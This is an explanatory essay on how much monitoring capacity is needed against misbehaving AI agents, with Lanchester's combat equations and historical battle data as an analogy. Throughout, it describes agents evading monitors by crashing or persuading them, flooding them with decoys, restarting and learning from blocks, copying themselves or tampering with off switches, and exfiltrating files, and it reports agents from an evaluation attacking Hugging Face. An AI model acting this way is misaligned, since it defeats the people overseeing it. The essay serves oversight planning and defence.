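# How much oversight capacity is needed relative to adversarial AI activity

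## What is being compared, and what would count as a threshold

A company runs thousands of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with little supervision. People cannot read everything the agents do, so the company uses other AI systems to monitor them and must decide what share of its computing power to devote to monitoring. One percent might be plenty, or the monitors might need as much computing power as the agents.

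That decision would be easier if there were a known ratio of oversight to misbehaviour below which oversight fails. Whether such a ratio exists depends partly on what counts as oversight and what counts as misbehaviour. *Oversight capacity* is the amount of AI activity that a defender can examine and act on in a given time, at a stated accuracy. *Adversarial activity* consists of actions by AI systems that work against the overseer's rules, whether or not a person told the system to take them. Using a password without permission counts, even if the agent was only trying to finish its assignment.

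*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term oversight capacity more broadly, to also include whether the people in charge understand the work well enough to control it. It also distinguishes capacity from oversight achieved, because a company can have the staff and tools but still skip the checks to save money or out of negligence.

A *force ratio* is the number of units on one side divided by the number on the other, such as one monitor for every ten agents. A *compute ratio* is the computing power used for oversight divided by the computing power used by the activity it must counter. The compute ratio depends on which activity is counted. Suppose that one in ten thousand of a company's agent actions is adversarial, that all actions use about the same amount of computing power, and that monitoring uses 1% as much as the agents do. Oversight then has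 a hundredth of the computing power of all the agents' actions, but a hundred times that of the adversarial ones. Since the company doesn't know in advance which actions are adversarial, it has to check all of them, and this can use up its advantage over the adversary.

A *monitor* is an AI system that reads another AI system's actions, outputs or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. Its *recall* is the share of adversarial actions it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions it flags. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested agents on paired tasks that differed in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, which made an action forbidden in one version and allowed in the other. The monitor flagged 84–98% of the violations and 7–14% of the same actions when the agent had permission. If ten of 10,000 sensitive actions were violations, a monitor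 with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would flag nine of the violations, and whoever reviewed the flags would have to find them among 999 false alarms.

### Three settings

It matters a good deal whose computers the adversary runs on. Some people use AI against a platform, for instance by running thousands of fake accounts with posts written by a language model. A large platform usually owns far more computing power than any one group of abusers. But it has to check everybody's posts, most of them innocent, so it can use very little computing power on each, while the abusers need it only for their own. Smaller institutions may not even have more total computing power than the abusers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives patent examination, court filings and academic peer review as cases where anyone may submit, so output can grow faster than the capacity to review it.

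When AI agents misbehave inside the organisation that runs them, the organisation owns all the computing power on both sides, so it sets the compute ratio through its own budget. An agent has only what its task gives it, unless it finds a way to take more. The organisation can also read the agent's reasoning, slow it down or shut it off, which no platform can do to a program on a stranger's computer. Chan and colleagues propose that companies measure how well they use this position. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of its working environment, and measure what percentage of the sabotage its ordinary checks catch. It would also record how it divides its computing power among its activities.

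AI-driven attacks on outside systems, such as a hospital's network or a software firm's servers, have no typical balance of computing power between attacker and defender. Bono's *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that open models and cheap commercial services have put AI-assisted attack within reach of every kind of attacker, so a defender may face a lone criminal with a rented model or something much larger. The attacker may even be another company's agents. In July 2026, 684 agents from an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by the count in Graber's *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026). Those agents had OpenAI's computing power behind them. The attack began as misbehaviour inside one organisation and became an intrusion into another, so the settings can overlap. Hugging Face suffered the damage, but OpenAI was the overseer with the computing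 power to prevent it.

### What a threshold would look like

A *capacity threshold* is a level of oversight capacity, relative to adversarial activity, at which the outcome changes sharply. The claim that one exists is stronger than the claim that more oversight is better, which means only that failures become rarer as capacity grows. Whether there is a threshold affects how a company should budget. If returns are gradual, it can stop wherever the next dollar of monitoring prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm. If there is a threshold, spending half of what is needed to reach it may achieve almost nothing, and spending twice what is needed may achieve hardly more than spending the right amount.

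Even the modest claim depends on what is being increased. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. In its model the reviewer tires, and past a certain point extra referrals make the outcome less safe. Referrals take up oversight capacity without adding to it, so the result is a warning about how a defender uses its reviewer's attention. A second reviewer could still help a great deal.

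Not every cutoff is a threshold in this sense. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, simulates a competition between AI work that supports oversight and AI work that undermines it. It treats a 10% share of uncooperative work as "high risk", a figure EleutherAI admits it picked somewhat arbitrarily. Such a limit can be sensible policy, but it gives no reason to think that oversight would fail if the share reached 11%.

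The chance of a serious failure might fall smoothly as oversight capacity per unit of adversarial activity rises. Bono's model of attack and defence produces a curve of this kind. In the model, the chance of a breach is the attacker's strength divided by the combined strength of both sides, a formula economists use for many kinds of contest. If the attacker uses only conventional methods, an undefended system is breached half the time, and the effectiveness of each unit of defence is one, then the chance of a breach is 1/(2 + *d*), where *d* is how intensively the defender deploys AI. That chance is 50% when *d* is zero, 33% when it is one, 25% when it is two and 10% when it is eight. Each added unit of defence helps less than the one before, and none is decisive. If the attacker can invest in AI too, each unit of defence is worth less, but the curve remains smooth.

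A queue shows how the curve can bend sharply. A reviewer who can handle 100 cases a day and receives 95 will keep up, apart from occasional delays. At 105 a day, the backlog grows by five cases daily. Increasing the load by about a tenth has turned a working system into one that keeps falling further behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Managers choose the exact limit, but there is a real bend in the curve somewhere near it.

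Sharp bends can also occur in quantities unrelated to the numbers on either side. Graber proves that a model of the July 2026 attack has an exact threshold in how strongly the agents believe that someone will check how they got their answers. Below that threshold, none of them attacks.

The worst curve has no safe level of oversight capacity. It may flatten out too high, because the monitor cannot recognise some kind of sabotage and will miss it however many copies the defender runs. Or the required capacity may keep rising. *Flow-by-Flow* observes that hiring raises review capacity in a straight line at best, while the load can compound. Suppose an office receives 100 cases a week, and this number doubles every year. The office can review 400 cases a week and hires enough people to add another 100 to that figure each year. By the third year it faces 800 cases a week with a capacity of 700.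 An office that starts with twice the capacity fails only one year later, in the fourth. The decisive question about any safeguard, according to *Flow-by-Flow*, is therefore whether it changes the growth rate of the load or only its level.

None of these shapes determines how quickly a failure would arrive. EleutherAI describes failure in its simulations as "generally smooth, but not necessarily slow". If AI labour grows exponentially, the median failing run reaches a 20% rate of uncooperative behaviour about 1.4 years after AI labour begins to contribute as much to AI development as human labour does, and the fastest runs reach it in about five months.

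### Why computing power is a poor unit

Computing power is attractive as a common unit because both sides use it and companies already track it. But Bono's *d* is an intensity of deployment, explicitly not a sum of money. A budget must first be turned into working defence, and the same budget can produce very different amounts of it.

A defender can use extra computing power to run more copies of a monitor, to let each copy reason for longer, or to run a stronger model. With more copies, the defender can check more of the agents' work. If a monitor catches 90% of the violations in what it reads but reads only a tenth of the work, it catches 9% of all violations. Ten times as many copies can read all the work and catch 90%. Any further copies can only reread the same work, and will probably miss many of the same violations.

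Longer reasoning helps less predictably. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents different budgets of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. When the budget rose twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time grew from roughly two hours of a skilled person's work to roughly fourteen. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. On a set of health questions, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found the strongest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. These agents were doing tasks, not monitoring others, but the pattern is discouraging for monitors because an attacker's agent can often test whether its exploit works,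 while a monitor can seldom check so clearly whether an odd-looking edit was sabotage.

*Progress Report* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an experiment in which agents worked on a hidden side task alongside their main one while another model tried to detect it. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A company that upgrades its agents but not its monitors may therefore lose oversight capacity even if its compute ratio stays the same.

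Monitoring methods can differ enormously in how much computing power they need. Fayyazi and colleagues' monitor applies a simple formula to the numbers inside the agent's own network just before the agent acts, using about a hundred-millionth of the agent's computing power. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning uses roughly ten times as much computing power as the agent, but it was only slightly better at forecasting violations at the moment of action. The formula requires access to the agent's internals and labelled examples of violations to calibrate it, so it is of little use against an agent run by someone else.

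Rearranging the work can also greatly reduce the computation needed for oversight. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of the classifiers that screen its models' outputs from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic now runs a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the first check flags.

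Oversight capacity also depends on human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and that human staff review about 50 of those flagged, or one in two thousand. Doubling the monitors' computing power might improve the flags, but it would not let staff review more of them. How much this matters depends on what AI reviewers, which often take a first pass, can settle by themselves. Where a person has to decide, volume quickly becomes a problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the review burden grows in direct proportion to the number of actions if each gets the same scrutiny, and that even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm the review queue when most actions are harmless. Security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts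 who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and cite a 71% burnout rate in the profession.

### Why people turn to models of combat

Military theorists have long studied how numbers trade off against quality. Lanchester's equations of attrition, from the time of the First World War, give a definite ratio for this tradeoff, which AI oversight lacks. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, applies the tradeoff to AI-run weapons. In one of its examples, recounted in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a threefold advantage in numbers offsets a nine-to-one advantage in lethality. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws on the same tradition and on arms-race theory to model a threshold between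 containment and runaway. These models are analogies for oversight. Monitors and agents do not shoot at each other, and a new copy may replace a stopped agent within a second, so a battlefield ratio applies to oversight only where its assumptions hold.

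## Lanchester's equations and the ratios they predict

In 1915 a Russian military writer, M. Osipov, published equations for how quickly two armies destroy each other. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester independently worked out much the same equations and published them in 1916, in a book on aircraft in war. The theory is named after Lanchester. In *De Physica Belli*, a review of the theory for the US Army, Fowler (1995) also counts two Americans, Chase and Fiske, among its main contributors.

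Lanchester's theory describes how much better each unit on the smaller side must be to make up for its side's lower numbers. The quality needed depends on the kind of fighting, because numbers matter far more when many soldiers can fire at the same opponent than when each can fight only the man in front of him.

### Aimed fire: the square law

Call the two sides Blue and Red. Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of units they still have in action, and let *b* and *r* be their *effectiveness*, meaning how many opposing units one Blue or one Red unit puts out of action per unit of time. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, write Lanchester's equations for aimed fire as

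d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

Blue loses units at a rate equal to the number of Red units still firing times the effectiveness of each. The number of Blue units does not affect this rate, because a Red soldier who has hit one target aims at another.

To find out who wins, divide one equation by the other, which removes time:

d*B*/d*R* = *rR*/*bB*, or *bB* d*B* = *rR* d*R*

Integrating from the start of the battle, when the sides have *B*₀ and *R*₀ units, to any later moment gives

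*b*(*B*₀² − *B*²) = *r*(*R*₀² − *R*²)

The quantity *bB*² − *rR*² therefore stays constant throughout the battle. If *bB*₀² is larger than *rR*₀², the difference stays positive, so Red must run out of units first and Blue wins. Under this *square law*, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers.

Suppose 300 units fight 100 and all are equally effective. The difference of the squares is 90,000 − 10,000 = 80,000, and its square root is about 283, which is the number of units the larger side has left after wiping out the smaller one. It loses only about 17. The larger side has three shooters for every target, and the return fire is spread over three times as many units, so its numbers count twice. The imbalance grows as the smaller side shrinks. The 100 would have to be nine times as effective to fight the 300 to a draw.

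Concentrating forces helps for the same reason. If 300 units fight 300 equally strong opponents all at once, neither side survives, but if they fight those opponents in three groups of 100, one after another, they win with about 245 units left.

### One-to-one fighting and unaimed fire: the linear law

Now put the armies in a narrow pass, with spears. However many men stand behind, only those at the front can fight, one against one. With *k* duels going on at a time, Blue loses *rk* units per unit of time and Red loses *bk*. Dividing one by the other gives d*B*/d*R* = *r*/*b*, in which the numbers no longer appear, and integrating gives

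*b*(*B*₀ − *B*) = *r*(*R*₀ − *R*)

Under the *linear law*, fighting strength is effectiveness times numbers. When 300 units fight 100 equally effective ones, the larger side loses one unit for each it destroys and finishes with 200. A side with a third of the numbers needs three times the effectiveness to draw, and neither side gains by splitting the enemy and fighting it one group at a time.

Unaimed fire leads to the same law by another route. Gunners who shell a wood without seeing the soldiers in it will hit more of them when the wood is full. Each side's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

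d*B*/d*t* = −*rRB* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bBR*

The division cancels the product of *B* and *R*, leaving the equation for duels. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) matches the duel equation to ancient combat with blades, the unaimed version to modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

Atkinson and colleagues point out that *b* and *r* in the equations for unaimed fire are rates per enemy unit present, so they are different quantities from the *b* and *r* of aimed fire. A unit's effectiveness measured in one kind of fighting therefore can't be used in the equations for the other.

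One compromise between the two laws is Osipov's "3/2 law", which Fowler analyses. In it, strength grows with numbers to the power of 1.5, so a side with a third of the numbers would need to be about 5.2 times as effective.

### Jets against drones

Burdette and six co-authors use the square law to compare quantity and quality in their RAND report on AI and warfare. In their historical example, as ScienceBlog recounts it, the German Me 262 jet fighter of 1945 was roughly nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang, but three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel that advantage. They suggest that nine to one is about the largest advantage in quality anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

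ScienceBlog also describes a future battle in which 300 jets with the same ninefold edge meet 950 cheap drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win, with about 304 left. Nine hundred drones would have fought the jets to a draw. The jets would shoot down nine drones for each jet lost if the numbers were equal, but against 950 drones they start at only 2.8, and that ratio falls as the battle continues.

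The report also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as an uncrewed fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that price ratio, the 950 drones in the imagined battle would cost as much as 202 jets, a third less than the force they defeat.

Under the linear law, the jets would win instead, with 194 left, because their strength would be 9 × 300 = 2,700 against the drones' 950. The other side would need 2,700 drones for a draw, which would cost nearly twice as much as the jets. The case for buying the swarm therefore depends heavily on which law is right. The next section covers whether real air battles follow the square law.

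### The same sums in computing power

Monitors and AI agents also differ in effectiveness and in how much computing power they use, so the same algebra is easy to apply to them, though its assumptions may not hold. As an invented example, suppose a monitor uses a tenth as much computing power as an adversarial agent and puts agents out of action at a quarter of the rate at which an agent puts monitors out of action. An agent might put a monitor out of action by crashing it, persuading it to approve everything, or keeping it busy with decoys.

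With *M* monitors and *A* agents, the two sides are equal under the square law when

¼*M*² = *A*², so *M* = 2*A*

Two monitors per agent, at a tenth of the price each, make a break-even compute ratio of 0.2. Under the linear law,

¼*M* = *A*, so *M* = 4*A*

and the ratio is 0.4. In general, if a monitor costs *c* times as much as an agent and is *e* times as effective, the break-even ratio is *c*/√*e* under the square law and *c*/*e* under the linear law.

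The gap between the two laws' predictions widens as monitors get weaker. If each monitor had a hundredth of an agent's effectiveness and used the same compute as before, the defender would need a compute ratio of 1 under the square law and 10 under the linear law. A defender who plans to rely on monitors that use very little compute therefore needs to know which law applies.

A related choice is how to divide a fixed budget of computing power, *C*. The defender can run many small copies or a few large ones. If each copy gets *k*, there are *C*/*k* copies. Suppose that effectiveness grows as *k* to the power *a*. Then total strength is proportional to

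*k*^*a* × (*C*/*k*)² = *C*² × *k*^(*a* − 2) under the square law

*k*^*a* × (*C*/*k*) = *C* × *k*^(*a* − 1) under the linear law

When the exponent on *k* is negative, giving each copy more computing power makes the whole force weaker. Many small copies beat a few large ones if *a* is below 2 under the square law, or below 1 under the linear law. If *a* is 1.5, doubling a copy's computing power makes it 2.8 times as effective. Merging pairs of copies into copies twice the size would then cut the force's strength by 29% under the square law and raise it by 41% under the linear law.

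The AISI experiment on token budgets gives a rough idea of a real value of *a*. With twenty times the token budget, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks about seven times as long. If task length were a fair measure of effectiveness, *a* would be about 0.65, and many copies would win under both laws. It probably isn't, because seven agents that can each manage a two-hour task may be unable to complete a fourteen-hour one together, just as a hundred monitors that cannot follow a piece of code may all approve it.

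Taken literally, the formula also implies using infinitely many copies with almost no computing power each, but real monitors have a minimum useful size. Adding monitors also stops helping once there is nothing left for them to read, whereas under the square law a side's rate of exchange improves in proportion to its numerical advantage, without limit. Fowler discusses this lack of diminishing returns as one of the standard objections to Lanchester's theory. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, notes that concentrating an army helps only until the next unit has no room to move and fire.

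### What the equations assume

According to Atkinson and colleagues, the aimed-fire equations require every unit to be fighting, to aim at particular targets, to notice when it has put a target out of action, and to move quickly to another. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) also specifies that the two forces are exposed to each other and receive no reinforcements. The equations also assume that dead soldiers stay dead and that soldiers don't change sides, both of which are obvious on a battlefield. In their basic form, the equations run until one side has no units left.

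Real armies break several of these conditions, and Atkinson and colleagues calculate the effects of three such breaches. They begin with a Blue side that cannot tell which targets are already out of action, so it wastes more and more of its fire as the battle goes on. Blue's strength still follows the square law rather than the linear law, but it counts for only half as much. To compensate, Blue must double its effectiveness or bring 41% more units. Decoys and cover weaken Blue further, and the same problem arises with any opponent who must be found before being stopped.

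Terrain may also keep part of a force out of the fight. At the battle of Ein-A-Tinna in 1982, thirty Israeli tanks faced six Syrian ones, but the ground forced the Israelis into a single column. The Syrians were in effect fighting them one at a time, and won. If Blue can deploy only a fraction *μ* of its initial force at once, and replaces each loss from its reserve, its strength shrinks by a factor of *μ*(2 − *μ*). A force that can deploy only half its units at once therefore loses a quarter of its strength. A force of thirty that can deploy only one unit at a time would have to be roughly fifteen times as effective to make up for it, on top of any penalty for wasted fire.

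Finally, most armies give up before the last man falls. Suppose Blue withdraws when it is down to a fraction *β* of its initial numbers, and suffers from the other two handicaps as well. Then the sides are equal when

*rR*₀²/*bB*₀² = (2*μ* − *μ*² − *β*²)/2

If Blue can deploy a third of its force and withdraws when a quarter is left, the right-hand side is 0.247. Blue then needs to be about four times as effective as Red, or twice as numerous, to have an even chance. With the same handicaps, the hypothetical monitors' break-even compute ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which happens to equal the linear law's ratio without handicaps.

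Handicaps on both sides partly cancel. Suppose Blue can deploy a quarter of its force and Red half. If both can see which targets are still live, Blue's strength counts for 58% of what it would with equal deployment. If neither can, the figure is 82%, because Red wastes part of its advantage on targets already out of action.

They also found that, against aimed fire, a side that can deploy less than half of its force gains more from deploying one more of its existing units than from adding one to the reserve. With three of ten tanks in action, deploying a fourth helps more than buying an eleventh that has to wait. A company can rent more computing power in minutes, but a monitor without access to the agents' logs, or without authority to block anything, is like a tank in reserve. By analogy, a company with most of its monitors in that position should give them the access or authority they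 lack before it buys more.

### Do the assumptions hold for monitors and agents?

A stopped AI agent can start again, and a defender who runs the AI system can switch all of it off. Neither has a real counterpart in battle. The table covers each assumption separately.

| Assumption | When a blocked agent can restart | When the defender can switch everything off |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can see its targets | The monitor has to find the agent again after every restart | Unnecessary: the switch also stops agents that nobody has found |
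| Units are identical and independent | Copies are identical but not independent: a trick that fools one monitor will probably fool the rest | One decision stops every agent |
| Losses are permanent | False | True while the switch stays off |
| Units never change sides | Doubtful: a restarted agent may go back to harmless work | Matters only if the adversary gains control of the switch |
| No reinforcements | False: every restart is a reinforcement | True unless copies are running elsewhere |
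| The fight goes on to exhaustion | It may never end | The defender can end it at any time |

The equations also assume that each side can destroy the other. This assumption fails even if no one restarts an agent, because an agent that hides a flaw in code does not harm its monitor. If agents cannot disable monitors, *r* is zero and any number of monitors will eventually win. There is then no critical force ratio, and the remaining question is how much harm the agents do before they lose.

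The total harm still depends on the numbers of agents and monitors. Suppose ten monitors each permanently stop one agent an hour. A hundred agents last ten hours and do 500 agent-hours of misbehaviour. Two hundred agents last twenty hours and do 2,000. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the harm, so the defender would need four times as many monitors to hold it at 500 agent-hours. Harm grows with the square of the number of agents, which resembles Lanchester's square law, but there is no threshold.

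Agents can harm monitors in some cases, and the damage may be worse than losing the monitor. According to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND report, an adversary who compromises an AI security monitor in effect gains the entire network. Lanchester's equations would count a captured monitor as one unit lost to the defence, but it also helps the attacker by approving whatever the attacker does.

### Restarts

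When stopped agents can restart, monitors have to keep stopping them to hold down the number running. Suppose there are 1,000 adversarial agents and each restarts ten minutes after being stopped, on average, so a tenth of the stopped agents return every minute. Each monitor can stop two agents a minute, always knows where to find a running one, and comes to no harm itself. With 20 monitors, 40 agents are stopped every minute, and the numbers settle at 400 stopped and 600 running, when 40 also return every minute. With 40 monitors, 200 agents are running. With 50, none are running, so more monitors would make no difference.

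So there is a threshold here, but it is not Lanchester's. The monitors suppress all the agents once

monitors × stops per monitor per minute = agents × restarts per stopped agent per minute

The formula has no squared terms, and the restart time matters as much as the number of agents. If agents restarted after one second instead of ten minutes, the defender would need 30,000 monitors instead of 50, so a force ratio that leaves out the restart time is useless in this setting.

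The threshold also depends on the monitors always having a target in sight. If they have to search, and find fewer agents when fewer are running, there is no threshold. Fifty monitors would then leave 500 agents running, a hundred would leave 333, and five hundred would leave 91. This is the same distinction that Lanchester's theory makes between aimed and unaimed fire, except that here it determines whether a threshold exists.

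Control over the restart time depends on the setting. Inside a company, the company's own scheduling software often restarts agents by rerunning failed jobs. Making agents wait twice as long before they return halves the number of monitors needed, and requiring someone to look at a blocked job before it runs again may take fewer resources than either a longer wait or more monitors. A platform that bans fake accounts has less control, since the abusers decide how quickly to open new ones. If they can also increase their numbers, modeling that growth requires different equations.

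A restarted agent may also learn from its failure. If it keeps notes on what the monitor blocked, it can try something else next time, and the monitor's effectiveness falls with each round, whereas effectiveness is constant in Lanchester's equations. Restarting the agent without its notes removes this advantage, though the agent may then keep repeating the same attempt.

### The off switch

The analogy fits even less well when there is an off switch, which stops a thousand agents as easily as ten. The outcome then depends on how long someone takes to use the switch, not on the force ratio. In the earlier example of a hundred agents and ten monitors, shutting everything down after one hour would have limited the misbehaviour to about 95 agent-hours, compared with 500 if the monitors had stopped the agents one by one. Extra monitors help to the extent that they lead to an earlier shutdown.

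In Atkinson and colleagues' model, a side that reaches its limit of losses withdraws, and its opponent holds the field. A company that reaches its limit and switches off its agents stops the adversary, but it also stops all the harmless work, which is usually most of the work, so it cannot do this at every alarm. If a monitor raises many false alarms, acting on them interrupts a lot of harmless work, and staff who have shut down a system for nothing a few times may wait too long when the threat is real. Monitor accuracy therefore still matters a great deal, even where the number of monitors hardly does.

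Only the operator of the agents has this switch. A hospital under attack can disconnect its own network, but the attacker's machines keep running. Even when an organisation runs the agents itself, the switch fails if an agent has already copied itself elsewhere or can interfere with the switch.

The switch is also useless against harm that happens all at once. Lanchester's equations treat fire as a steady stream in which each bullet does a little damage. Davis contrasts this with the naval researcher Wayne Hughes's work on missiles, which arrive in salvos and can each do great damage, so a weaker fleet that strikes first can destroy a stronger one before it fires back. Some misbehaviour by AI agents does gradual damage, such as a slow run of small flaws added to a company's code. But an agent that sends out a secret file in its first minute is more like a missile. The monitor has to check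 that action before it takes effect, because neither a larger force nor a faster shutdown can get the file back afterwards.

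## Whether battles obey the equations or the three-to-one rule

The square law and the linear law predict different winners between the jets and the drones, and different amounts of computing power for a company with weak monitors. Analysts have tested both laws on battles with good casualty records. The square law has had one impressive success and many failures. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, call the evidence for it in the outcomes of battles "scant", even though they argue that the law shaped how humans evolved to assess a fight.

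### Iwo Jima

The successful test was the battle of Iwo Jima, an island that US forces took from Japan in early 1945. In 1954 the analyst J. Engel compared the square law with daily records of American troop strength and found a good match. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* cites a 2022 re-evaluation by Stymfal, in which the square law explained 99.4% of the variation in the data, compared with 94% for the logarithmic law and 90% for the linear law. Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's, as if more soldiers only meant more people to hit.

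The square law left only about a fifteenth as much variation unexplained as the linear law did. That is a real difference, but the test was easy, since every law explained at least 90% of the variation. American strength followed a fairly smooth curve over the 36 days, and analysts can adjust each law's coefficients until it fits that curve closely. The records also lack a daily count of Japanese troops, so analysts have to calculate it from the equations they are testing.

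Iwo Jima fit Lanchester's assumptions unusually well. The garrison could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements, and it fought almost to the last man.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Larger battles gave much worse results. The two that analysts have studied most closely are the Ardennes, where Germany attacked the western Allies in December 1944, and Kursk, where it attacked the Soviet Union in July 1943. For both, researchers compiled databases of each side's strength and losses day by day. Analysts usually fit them with a general form of the equations:

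d*B*/d*t* = −*r* *R*^*p* *B*^*q* and d*R*/d*t* = −*b* *B*^*p* *R*^*q*

The exponent *p* sets how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and *q* how strongly they depend on its own. Dividing one side's equation by the other's shows that fighting strength is proportional to numbers raised to the power 1 + *p* − *q*. That power is 2 under the square law (*p* = 1, *q* = 0), 1 under the linear law for unaimed fire (*p* = 1, *q* = 1), and 0 under the logarithmic law (*p* = 0, *q* = 1), where numbers have no effect on who wins.

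Different authors got different exponents from the same battle, the Ardennes. Bracken concluded in 1995 that Lanchester's linear law fit it. Fricker, who used data from the whole campaign and added air sorties, concluded in 1998 that neither of Lanchester's laws did. In 2004 Lucas and Turkes found that many combinations of exponents fit about equally well, and none very well, which explains how the earlier authors could disagree.

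The exponents in the equations are almost impossible to estimate from battle data, partly because large armies shrink slowly. Suppose Blue goes from 100,000 men to 95,000 over ten days. Its predicted losses differ by about 5% at most depending on whether they are proportional to Red's numbers alone or to Red's numbers times Blue's. Real losses can double or halve from one day to the next, as an army attacks and then rests, and this variation hides so small a difference. The estimates also depend on choices such as whether to count only combat troops and how many men a tank is worth.

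*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* reports that analysts also divided the battle of Kursk into phases and weighted the forces, but still found no statistically significant relationship. *Lanchester Equations*, a collection of articles from the Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies historical combat data, says of the tests against the two databases, "They failed." The institute is not neutral, because it has its own combat model, but its director ran the projects that built both databases.

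Nobody has found coefficients for Lanchester's equations that carry over from one large battle to another. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* calls the equations the combat equivalent of Newton's second law of motion, but an engineer using Newton's law can measure a mass once and use it again in the next calculation.

Johnson and MacKay, summarizing the work since Engel, write that land, air and combined-arms battles usually fit the linear law better than the square law. If that also holds for drones, the 300 jets in the RAND report's example would beat the 950 drones. But the air records come from battles between piloted aircraft, and pilots who are losing can go home. Cheap drones may stay and fight, under conditions closer to those Lanchester assumed.

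Johnson and MacKay think that square-law conditions are rare because the weaker side works to avoid them. In 1866 Crazy Horse and 2,000 Sioux warriors surrounded 81 American soldiers and killed them all. The next year he led about 1,000 men against 26 soldiers and a handful of armed civilians, who had taken cover behind a ring of wagons. This attack failed, partly because the soldiers had new breech-loading rifles and several thousand rounds, and partly because the warriors came up a narrow ravine, where only those in front could shoot. Modern weapons can limit a force's fire in a similar way. Johnson and MacKay cite a study of troops in training in which automatic fire pinned soldiers down and spoiled their aim. A force could then take hits in proportion to its own numbers instead of the enemy's, as under the logarithmic law.

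### Sixty battles in Italy

One possible defence of the equations is that they describe fighting, and a long campaign is mostly waiting. In a simulation of Korean War battles, analysts could predict casualties to within 1 to 13% when they made the simulated units follow the real units' tactics. Janice Fain therefore expected better results from short battles. Fain's 1977 article, which the Dupuy Institute reprints, examined 60 engagements from the Allied campaign in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of which lasted two or three days.

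For each engagement, Fain compared one side's numerical advantage with its exchange ratio, the number of casualties it inflicted for each one it suffered. Under the square law, doubling the numerical advantage should double the exchange ratio, which gives a slope of 1 when both are on logarithmic scales. Under the linear law, the exchange ratio should stay the same, for a slope of 0. The slope in the Italian data was −0.594, meaning that doubling the numerical advantage went with inflicting about a third fewer casualties for each one suffered. An earlier analyst, Willard, found slopes between −0.27 and −0.87 for battles from 1618 to 1905.

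A slope of −0.594 corresponds to *p* − *q* in the general equations, so strength would grow only as the 0.41 power of numbers. Having three times as many men would help about as much as a 56% advantage in effectiveness. Taken literally, Willard's and Fain's slopes imply that soldiers become deadlier as their comrades fall, which nobody believes. Fain's points were also so scattered that a line sloping the other way would have fitted almost as well.

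A more likely explanation is that commanders send more men where they expect more resistance. If the larger force is usually the one attacking a fortified ridge, large forces will appear to fight badly. This fits another of Fain's calculations, in which the slope rose to +0.466 when she replaced the numbers of men with scores for "combat power". The scores took account of terrain, weather, defensive positions and sometimes morale and leadership. However, military historians worked them out for battles whose results they already knew, and Fain conceded that using them somewhat distorted Lanchester's idea.

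Companies that study their own oversight records could easily make the same mistake. A sensible company assigns the most monitors to its riskiest agents. Its records may then show that the most monitored agents cause the most trouble, even if every monitor helps. To learn what an extra monitor achieves, the company has to vary the number of monitors on similar agents doing similar work.

### Helmbold's advantage

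The operations researcher Robert Helmbold looked for something that would predict victory better than the force ratio. If the square law holds, an analyst can work backwards from a battle's losses to the two sides' relative strength. Let *s* be the fraction of a side that survives. Rearranging the square law gives

*bB*₀²/*rR*₀² = (1 − *s*ᵣ²)/(1 − *s*ᵦ²)

where *s*ᵣ is Red's surviving fraction and *s*ᵦ is Blue's. Suppose 10,000 Blue attackers lose 10% of their men and 5,000 Red defenders lose 20%. The right-hand side is 0.36/0.19, or about 1.9, so Blue was the stronger side. Since Blue had twice the numbers, which count fourfold, each defender must have been about 2.1 times as effective as each attacker.

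Helmbold fitted an advantage parameter of this kind to historical battles and found that it matched the winner far better than the force ratio did. A good match is nearly guaranteed, because the parameter is calculated from casualties and the side that loses a smaller share of its men usually wins. For the same reason, the parameter can't be calculated before a battle, when a general would need to know the defender's advantage to make a forecast.

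Results from past battles can predict the next one only if it resembles them, which is more reasonable to expect with software than with armies. A company that has measured how often a monitor stops a certain agent can expect about the same rate tomorrow if the agent, the monitor and the tasks stay the same. If the company upgrades the agent, the measured rate may not apply to the new version.
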